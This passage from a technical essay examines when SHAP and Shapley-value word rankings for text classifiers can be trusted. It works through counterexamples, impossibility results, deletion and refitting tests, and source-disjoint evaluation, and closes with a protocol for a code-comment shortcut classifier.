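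Later papers extended the result. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such functions exist for any number of yes-or-no features, and *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) constructs more classifiers in which an irrelevant feature has the largest score. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) counts how often irrelevant features outscore relevant ones in several classifiers. It reports that SHAP was more trustworthy on the parity5+5 dataset, where all but one feature was relevant.

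*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a smaller example with a regression tree. With words as the features, the tree gives a comment a score of 1 if it contains "hack". Without "hack", the score is 1.5 if the comment contains "todo" and −0.5 if it doesn't. Each word again occurs in half of all comments, so the average score is 0.75.

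In a comment with both words, "hack" alone guarantees the score of 1. Adding "hack" first raises the expected score from 0.75 to 1, while adding it after "todo" lowers the expected score from 1.25 to 1. These effects cancel, so "hack" gets a SHAP value of 0, but "todo" gets 0.25.

### A corrected score and its costs

Marques-Silva and Huang concluded in 2023 that Shapley values were fundamentally flawed as explanations. They later attributed the flaw to the value function and kept the Shapley formula. *The Explanation Game – Rekindled* (2025) assigns a group of features a payoff of 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. Irrelevant features then always score zero. In the tree example, "hack" scores 1 and "todo" scores 0. In the four-word example, each keyword scores a third and "resolved" scores 0.

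These scores are hard to calculate. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) finds that value functions of this kind are at least as hard to compute as the usual ones. The guarantee also has to hold for every possible input, including combinations of words that no programmer would write.

The corrected scores also ignore evidence against the predicted class. The linear classifier with a constant of −3 and coefficients of 2.5 for "hack", 2 for "todo" and 0.5 for "remove" gives a comment containing only "todo" log-odds of −1, so it predicts no shortcut. Without "hack", the log-odds cannot rise above −0.5, so the absence of "hack" guarantees the prediction. "Todo" is irrelevant by this definition, although it raises the probability of a shortcut from 5% to 27%. With the word frequencies used earlier, SHAP gives "todo" 1.8 and the absence of "hack" −0.05. Most people who ask why the classifier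 came close to flagging this comment would want to see "todo" on the list.

The conflict arises here because relevance is defined by the yes-or-no decision, while SHAP explains the log-odds. If we define relevance by the log-odds instead, the conflict disappears for linear classifiers. Every word with a nonzero coefficient is then relevant, because changing its value always changes the log-odds, and interventional SHAP gives every other word a score of zero. The counterexamples therefore matter mainly for tree classifiers and for explanations of final decisions.

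Vidal and Ferry accept that Shapley methods can give misleading importance scores for certain model structures. A ranking by relevance helps someone who needs to know which facts guaranteed a decision. SHAP is closer to what most readers want when they ask how the evidence in a comment added up.

### Inferring what happens if a word is deleted

A word such as "hack" can have a positive SHAP value even if deleting it doesn't lower the score, although people often read the value as a forecast that the score will fall. Three models show why. Model A is Létoffé and colleagues' tree, model B is linear, and model C is another tree. Each word occurs in half of all comments, independently of the other.

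| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with both words | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score with "todo" only | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Score with "hack" only | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Score with neither word | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| SHAP of "hack" in a comment with both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SHAP of "todo" in a comment with both | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Effect of deleting "hack" from that comment | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

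The average score is 0.75 in all three models, so the SHAP explanations of the comment with both words are identical. But deleting "hack" raises the score in model A, leaves it unchanged in model B and lowers it in model C, so a reader can't tell from the explanation alone what deleting the word will do.

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2024) proves a general result of this kind for attribution methods that are linear (the attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of their attributions) and complete (the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline). SHAP has both properties. If the class of possible models is rich enough, such a method can do no better than random guessing at some questions about how a model responds to changes in a feature. The attributions alone cannot rule out models that behave in opposite ways,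 but this does not mean that SHAP fails for every model in the class.

This problem arises only for richer classes of models than linear classifiers. If the model is known to be linear, a word's coefficient is φ/(x − μ), where φ is its SHAP value, x is its value in the document, and μ is its average. For a word coded as present or absent, with document frequency p, deleting the word changes the log-odds by −φ/(1 − p). If "todo" has a SHAP value of 1.8 and a frequency of 10%, its coefficient is 2, so deleting it lowers the log-odds by 2. The coefficient gives this answer more directly than the SHAP value does. For a tree, deleting the word and running the classifier again gives the exact effect with less work than computing SHAP values.

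In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar and colleagues (2020) argue more broadly that the mathematical properties of Shapley values do not make them suitable for the purposes people have when they ask for an explanation. The three models support this argument. All the SHAP values satisfy the Shapley axioms, but the axioms do not require the values to predict the effect of an edit.

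### Choosing the best set of words

A ranking can also serve to pick a set of words, such as the ones to highlight in a comment. Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *TreeGrad-Ranker*, define a good set as one that gives a high expected score when only its words are known, while the remaining words give a low expected score on their own. In symbols, the aim is to find the set S that maximises

$$\tfrac12\bigl[v(S)-v(N\setminus S)\bigr]$$

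where N is the set of all words and v(S) is the expected score when only the words in S are known. This objective is closely related to two common tests of rankings. The insertion test reveals features from the top of the ranking down and averages the expected scores along the way, so higher is better. The deletion test, in their version, starts from the bottom, and lower is better.

Li, Yu and Low prove that attribution methods that are linear in the model's payoffs, including SHAP, cannot reliably solve this problem when there are more than three features, because for any such method there are two sets of features that its scores cannot reliably compare. Following Bilodeau and colleagues, the proof treats the comparison as a hypothesis test. A test's score is its worst-case chance of being right when the first set is better plus its worst-case chance of being right when it is not, so a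 perfect test scores 2 and a coin flip scores 1. No test that uses only the attributions can score above 1 for those two sets.

Exact SHAP values can rank words wrongly because they lose information. Ten words form 1,024 groups, each with its own payoff, and SHAP reduces these payoffs to ten numbers. Some very different sets of payoffs must therefore have the same SHAP values.

The claim in the paper's summary that linear methods are "no better than random" at this task is stronger than the theorem. The theorem guarantees only that this is true for at least one pair of sets, and it allows any payoffs, including ones that no trained tree would produce. It therefore does not show that SHAP usually picks bad sets.

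The paper also shows that the top k features in a SHAP ranking are the best set of that size for the linear game that most closely approximates the real one. SHAP therefore does well when the approximation is close. In a linear classifier with interventional SHAP, the approximation is exact for the log-odds. The best set is then all the words with positive SHAP values, and the ranking solves the problem. In a tree, the quality of the ranking depends on how much the words interact.

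Li, Yu and Low's method optimises the objective directly. It gives each feature a probability of being known, starting at one half, and repeatedly adjusts these probabilities to increase the objective. A feature's score is the rate at which the objective would rise with that feature's probability, averaged over the process. These scores satisfy all the axioms that characterise Shapley-like values except linearity.

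In tests with decision trees on nine datasets, using 200 predictions from each, the new method did significantly better than Shapley values and related scores on the insertion test and was competitive on the deletion test. This is a gain for anyone who wants to highlight a set of words, but the comparison favors the new method because it optimises almost the same quantity that the tests measure.

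Li, Yu and Low also found a numerical problem in Linear TreeShap, a fast algorithm for exact SHAP values. The algorithm is mathematically correct, but it inverts a matrix that magnifies rounding errors. The matrix's condition number, which limits how much errors can grow, already exceeds 100,000 for trees of depth 20. In their tests, Linear TreeShap's errors were up to 10¹⁵ times those of their alternative, TreeGrad-Shap. The ratio is this large partly because TreeGrad-Shap's errors are so small. But text classifiers can have deep trees (the tweet classifier allowed a depth of 30), so an "exact" algorithm may still give inaccurate values.

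TreeGrad-Shap computes Shapley values without inverting the matrix. It gives every feature the same probability t of being known, and calculates how fast the expected score rises as each feature becomes more likely to be known. The Shapley value is the average of this rate over all t between 0 and 1. For a tree of depth D, the rate is a polynomial in t of degree at most D − 1, so a weighted average over about D/2 well-chosen values of t gives the exact answer.

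### What a score of zero means

A reader may want to drop all words with a score of zero. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, examine when this is justified. A word can be unimportant because the model ignores it, because it has no association with the label, because accuracy would not suffer without it, or because changing it would have no causal effect. These conditions often disagree, and a Shapley value of zero has a different meaning for each value function:

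| Payoff of a group of words | Words that always get zero | Can other words get zero too? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score, interventional | Words the model ignores | Yes, if their effects cancel |
| Expected score, observational | Ignored words that are independent of all other words | Yes, if their effects cancel |
| Accuracy of the best possible model with only those words | Words that add no accuracy to any group | No |
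| 1 if the words guarantee the prediction, otherwise 0 | Words irrelevant to the prediction | No |

In the last two rows, adding a word to a group never lowers the payoff, so a word's contributions can't cancel out. If their average is zero, each one must be zero. Contributions to the expected score can cancel because adding a word can raise or lower it, as happened with "hack" in the regression tree.

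Raskutti and colleagues note that nobody has shown that such cancellation is common in practice. Averaging absolute values over many comments also reduces the problem. In the regression tree, "hack" has a SHAP value of 0 in comments with "todo" but 0.5 or −0.5 in comments without it, so its mean absolute SHAP value is 0.25. If words occur independently and the average covers all possible comments, any word that affects the tree's output has a mean absolute SHAP value above zero.

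A word can also score above zero when it adds nothing to the other words. Suppose that "temporary" is associated with shortcuts only because programmers who write it often write "todo" too. "Temporary" alone gives an R² of 0.2, and "todo" gives 0.5 with or without "temporary", so dropping "temporary" would not lower R². Its Shapley share of R² is still 0.1, the average of the 0.2 it adds when it enters first and the 0 it adds when it enters second. A positive Shapley share is therefore not enough reason to keep a word when shortening the vocabulary.

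Raskutti and colleagues saw this effect in simulations with 18 features. In one, each feature in a chain influenced the next, and only the last was needed for prediction. SAGE, the Shapley method that divides the reduction in loss among features, did worst there because it credited the earlier features.

A variant called MinShap avoids this by taking the smallest contribution a feature makes when added to any group of other features, instead of the average. It gave the earlier features no credit, but it also gave zero to every feature when the label depended only on combinations of features. One such label is positive when exactly one of two words is present, if the words occur independently and each appears in half of all comments.

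## How can a word ranking be tested before it is believed?

The right test depends on what the reader wants to conclude from a word ranking. Deleting the top words from a trained classifier shows whether that classifier relies on them. Training a new classifier without them shows whether the remaining words can replace them. Claims about new projects need a source-disjoint test, in which the classifier scores documents from projects or sources absent from its training data.

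| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient, document frequency and mean absolute SHAP side by side | Whether a word ranks high because of its weight or its frequency | Whether the word improves accuracy |
| Refitting on resampled documents | How much the ranks depend on the sample | Whether a stable word is relevant to the label |
| Deletion without refitting | Which words move this classifier's output | Whether another classifier would need them |
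| Deletion with refitting | Whether other words contain the same information | Which words the original classifier used |
| Scoring or deleting correlated words as a group | How much a shared signal matters | Which word in the group is responsible |
| Source-disjoint test | How well the whole classifier transfers | Which words failed to transfer |
| Baseline without words | Whether something other than words could explain the accuracy | Whether the classifier relies on it |

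### Three numbers beside each word

The easiest check is to print each word's coefficient, document frequency and mean absolute SHAP in one table. In a linear classifier with present-or-absent words, the mean absolute SHAP should equal 2p(1 − p)|β|, where p is the fraction of documents containing the word and β is its coefficient. If it doesn't, the software may have used a small background sample or explained probabilities instead of log-odds. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* includes a similar check for logistic regression, in which sampling-based SHAP values matched the exact linear formula with an error below 0.000005.

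If the numbers match, a reader can see whether a word's rank comes from a large coefficient or from being common. Adding the number of projects that contain each word is easy and shows which words are common in only one project.

### Minimum counts and signed values

Some studies exclude rare words before ranking. Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, trained classifiers to predict applicants' gender from 8,992 letters to a US medical residency program, after anonymising the names and replacing male terms such as "he" with female ones. To reduce noise, they ranked only tokens (words or parts of words) that appeared at least 20 times.

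A rough calculation shows why this helps. In the ten-project comment data, 9.4% of the comments admit a shortcut. Among 1,000 words that are unrelated to shortcuts and occur in five comments each, about 73 would by chance have at least 40% of their occurrences in shortcut comments. If each word occurred in 20 comments instead, fewer than one would be expected to reach 40%.

The threshold should apply to the number of documents containing a word, because a single document can repeat a word 20 times. A threshold can also hide a rare outlet name, which is a problem for anyone looking for shortcuts that the classifier should not use. An analyst can list the excluded words with large coefficients separately.

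Alexander and colleagues also kept the sign of the SHAP values. They listed the tokens with the highest and lowest average values, which gave "humanitarian" and "delightful" for women and "military" and "humble" for men. A list ranked by mean absolute value would have mixed the women's and men's words together.

In a linear bag-of-words classifier, a word's SHAP values average zero over the background documents, so their signed average is useless for ranking words. Averaging only over documents that contain the word gives a score with the same sign as the word's coefficient. Unlike mean absolute SHAP, this score doesn't rank words lower for being rare, so setting a minimum count is more important.

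A report should also state which class the sign of each attribution refers to. *Interpretable Predictability-Based AI Text Detection* (Skurla, Macko and Simko, 2026) used signed SHAP values to examine tree classifiers of machine-written text. In the task of telling AI text from human text, a more varied vocabulary was evidence for "AI". In the task of identifying which language model wrote a text, it was evidence for some models and against others.

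### Refitting on resampled documents

An analyst can test how much a ranking depends on the sample by drawing documents with replacement until the new sample is as large as the original collection, then retraining the classifier and ranking the words again. *RoSHAP* (2026), which proposes a ranking score based on many refits, notes that each of these bootstrap samples contains about 63.2% of the original documents. Ten refits take a hundredth of the time of a thousand. Ten samples together include nearly every document, but they give only a rough range of ranks. A word that drops out of the top ten in 10% of refits on average has a 35% chance of staying there in all ten.

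The results are most useful when reported for each word, for example as the range of its ranks and the share of refits in which it swaps places with a neighbour. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 models on a standard set of breast tumour measurements. Two measures of tumour cell size, perimeter and area, had a correlation of 0.98, and their order by SHAP differed in 48% of comparisons between models. A published order based on one such model correctly describes that model, but has about an even chance of being reversed in another.

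Accuracy doesn't reveal this instability. In the freight study, the top five features from different runs had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.80 for gradient boosting and 0.38 for one of the small neural networks, yet the average accuracies of all the trained models were within four percentage points of one another.

Resampling single comments makes project-specific words look more reliable than they are, because nearly every sample includes comments from every project. Resampling whole projects is a stricter test. With ten projects, each one is missing from about 35% of the samples, and so is any class name that occurs only in that project. A stable rank still shows only that the classifier learns the same pattern each time, and that pattern may not be a shortcut.

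### Deletion without refitting tests the model

An analyst can test whether a finished classifier relies on its top-ranked words by replacing their values in the test documents and measuring how much the predictions change. In the freight study, replacing the values of the top five shipment features ranked by SHAP changed the predicted probability by 18.3 percentage points on average, compared with 16.3 for LIME's top five and 4.7 for random features.

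That test replaced feature values with averages, but most of the features were yes-or-no indicators, which never take an average value in a real shipment. The study therefore repeated the test with values drawn at random from the training data. The changes were 19.3 points for SHAP, 17.9 for LIME and 5.9 for random features, so the choice of replacement made little difference.

Random words are too easy a comparison for text. Most words are absent from most comments, so deleting five random words changes almost nothing, and nearly any list of common words would do better. Random words with similar document frequencies are a fairer control. Even with that control, the test shows little about SHAP for the log-odds of a linear classifier, because SHAP passes it almost by definition.

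The test also cannot show that a word is relevant to the label. *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024) argues that methods that never refit the model can give credit to any feature the model uses, even one unrelated to the outcome.

When the analyst measures accuracy instead of the change in output, some of the loss may come from unfamiliar inputs. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in a large collection of photographs. An image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new classifier trained on the altered photographs reached 63.53%, so most of the information was still there. Deleting a few words from a comment is a milder change, since every comment already lacks most of the vocabulary, but deleting hundreds calls for the same caution.

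### Deletion with refitting tests the data

Hooker and colleagues propose deleting the top features from both the training and test data, then training a new classifier on what remains. If accuracy falls, the remaining words do not fully replace the deleted ones. If accuracy holds, either the deleted words were useless or other words contain the same information. Because retraining replaces the original classifier, the result describes the data and the training procedure, not that classifier. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) similarly notes that retraining shows which variables matter for accuracy, not which ones matter for a specific prediction.

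A simulation by Hooker and colleagues shows how far deletion tests with and without retraining can disagree. Only four of 16 features contained the signal, and the researchers deliberately ranked the other 12 first. Without retraining, deleting those 12 quickly lowered accuracy, which made the worst possible ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until they started deleting the informative features. The 12 features shared their noise with the informative four, so the original model probably used them as suppressors.

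Skurla and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the same tree classifier. Shuffling the values of a group of vocabulary-variety measures lowered the average F1 score by 0.035. Removing the group and retraining lowered it by only 0.012, probably because the new classifier used other features instead.

Small drops like these can come from chance in training. Adding 26 measures of style to one version of the classifier raised its average F1 scores by 0.002 to 0.010, which was within the variation between runs with different random seeds. Burk and colleagues recommend refitting the model several times when training involves randomness.

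Duplicate information can make a correct ranking fail the retraining test. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, give the example of a review that says a film is great and that the writer really liked it. If the classifier relies on "great", a correct ranking puts that word first. But a new classifier trained without "great" can use "liked" and do just as well. They therefore rank the words again with the new classifier, delete its top words too, and repeat.

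In a simulation that ranked features by linear coefficients, this recursive version, which recomputes the ranking after each deletion, matched the correct order of deletion. Ranking the features only once did worse. Madsen and colleagues left SHAP out of their experiments with neural networks because recomputing it would take too long, but the exact formula for a linear classifier makes recomputing it quick.

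An L1 penalty creates a similar problem. If the original classifier gave "auto" a coefficient of 2 and "generated" a coefficient of 0, a classifier retrained without "auto" will use "generated" instead. Hooker and colleagues advise retraining without the features that the original model ignored. Another option is to delete the two words together, which suits correlated words for the same reason that adding up their SHAP values does.

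The choice of accuracy measure matters too. Alexander and colleagues masked the ten top nouns, verbs and adjectives for each gender and retrained their classifiers. One classifier, based on the language model Llama 2, rose in accuracy from 61% to 69%, but its macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for men and women, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Calling every applicant male would give the same 69% and 0.41, since 69% of the letters were about men. The higher accuracy therefore does not show that the words had been a hindrance.

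For DistilBERT, masking the SHAP words lowered macro F1 from 0.577 to 0.550, and masking words chosen by TF-IDF lowered it to 0.563. Masking equally common random words would show how much of these drops is due to the choice of words.

### What a fake-news classifier learned

In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) applied several of these tests to a widely used fake-news corpus. The corpus contains 21,417 genuine articles, all from Reuters, and 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Published classifiers routinely exceed 98% accuracy on it.

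Verma found three obvious cues. Each article has a subject label, and the genuine articles use two labels that never occur among the fake ones. The name "Reuters" appears in 99.21% of the genuine articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. The corpus also contains many duplicates, so a random split puts 19% of the test articles in the training data as well. Verma removed these cues and retrained a logistic regression with an L2 penalty on TF-IDF values:

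| What the classifier could use | F1 |
|---|---|
| Subject label only, no article text | 1.000 |
| Title and text, uncleaned | 0.994 |
| Title and text without duplicates | 0.987 |
| Title and text without "Reuters" | 0.989 |
| Title and text without either | 0.981 |
| The same, without the 100 words with the largest coefficients | 0.960 |
| The same, without the 1,000 words with the largest coefficients | 0.926 |

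"Reuters" occurs in about 47% of articles, so its frequency factor 2p(1 − p) is almost at its maximum. It should therefore rank near the top by SHAP as well as by coefficient, unlike the name of one outlet among 260. Yet a classifier trained without "Reuters" loses only half a point of F1, because many other words distinguish the two groups of publishers.

After the cleaning, the words with the largest coefficients were "said" and weekday names for genuine articles, and "video" and "featured image" for fake ones. These words reflect how a news agency and a website format their articles. Verma concludes that the classifier recognises a style spread over the whole vocabulary. In such a corpus, a list of the top 20 words can be correct and still omit most of what the classifier uses. Deleting the suspicious words from the list would not remove the bias.

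### Holding out whole sources

A random split can hide how poorly a classifier transfers to new sources, as it did for the news classifier that lost nine points of accuracy on unseen outlets. Verma's corpus does not name the individual publishers, so Verma held out some of the subjects instead. The best linear classifier's F1 fell from 0.991 to 0.807. But only 12% of the held-out articles were fake, compared with 46% in the random split, and F1 falls when the positive class is rarer, even if the classifier is equally good at telling the classes apart. After resampling restored the original share, F1 was 0.943, so reporting only the 0.807 would have exaggerated the failure to transfer.

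Splitting the data by date and testing on later articles did not reveal the problem. With the class shares matched, F1 was 0.991, probably because publishers had kept their house styles. On LIAR, a separate collection of short political statements, three classifiers trained on the news corpus had an AUC of 0.54 to 0.57. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The difference in length may explain some of this failure, since the statements average 18 words and the articles 415.

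A source-disjoint test gives one score for the whole classifier. To find out which words transfer, an analyst can measure each top word's association with the label separately in every project and check whether it disappears or changes direction.

### Baselines that use no words

The subject-label classifier reached a perfect score without using any article's text. Such a baseline can also show that a plausible word list explains little. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) studied 6,661 source files that AI coding agents had contributed to. They trained classifiers on the files' words and short phrases to predict whether developers would later change a file, and tested them on repositories not used in training.

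The best token-based classifiers had an AUC of about 0.70. The tokens with the largest SHAP values included "key", "model", "config", "error" and "state", which suggests that developers often change code that handles configuration and connections between components. But a logistic regression that used only a file's size and its number of recent changes had an AUC of 0.78.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that the tokens add nothing to size and history. The two scores don't prove this, because adding a weaker predictor to a stronger one can still improve the predictions. Testing the conclusion would require a third model with all the features. The baseline still weakens the explanation based on configuration code, since "config" may rank highly because it occurs in large or busy files.

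Rahman and colleagues also checked whether SHAP could find the lines that developers would change. They scored each of 163,409 lines by the sum of its tokens' SHAP values. This ranking had an AUC of 0.546, slightly below the 0.552 from ranking lines by length. SHAP may still have described the classifier correctly. The classifier had learned from whole files, so there was no particular reason to expect its explanations to predict changes to single lines.

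Only 46.9% of LIME's top tokens were among SHAP's top 50, and even full agreement would not have compensated for the stronger baseline.

Baseline results are easy to overinterpret. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) examines classifiers that judge how two pieces of text are related. A baseline that sees only part of the input often does well at this task, which shows that a full classifier could ignore the rest (the context). But in experiments with edited contexts, the full classifiers often used the context correctly.

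A dataset can contain shortcuts even if a partial-input baseline does badly on it. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built datasets with trivial patterns that appear only in the full input, so no partial-input baseline can find them.

### A protocol for the comment classifier

Suppose a researcher wants a list of words that indicate shortcuts in any Java project, and has the 34,424 comments from ten projects, without duplicates. The researcher can proceed as follows:

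1. Train on nine projects and test on the tenth, once for each project. If the classifier does not transfer, its word list won't either.
2. Train a baseline on comment length and project name. In the pooled data, knowing only whether a comment comes from ArgoUML gives an AUC of about 0.62, because shortcuts are so common there.
3. Print each word's coefficient, mean absolute SHAP, number of comments and number of projects. Rank only words that occur in at least 20 comments and three projects, and list the others separately.
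4. Retrain with an extra yes-or-no feature for each project, without a penalty on these features. A word that merely identifies a project should lose its coefficient.
5. Retrain on 50 resamples of whole projects and report each word's range of ranks.
6. Delete the top 20 words, first without retraining and then with it. Compare both results with those for 20 random words of similar frequency.

This example uses three words and partly invented numbers to show how the results might look. The class name occurs at random in ArgoUML's comments, and its first coefficient is the one it would get in a model that included no other words.

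| | "todo" | ArgoUML class name | "kludge" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | 3,442 | 2,000 | 40 |
| Projects | 10 | 1 | 8 |
| Coefficient | 2 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Mean absolute SHAP | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.006 |
| Coefficient with project features added | 2 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Project resamples that include the word | 100% | 65% | 100% |

"Todo" belongs on the list by every measure. The class name ranks far above "kludge" by SHAP, but the researcher should leave it out because it has no effect once the model is given each comment's project. "Kludge" is too rare for its deletion to change accuracy noticeably, so step 6 can't confirm that it matters. It can stay on the list because it predicts shortcuts in several projects, with a note that its coefficient is based on only 40 comments.
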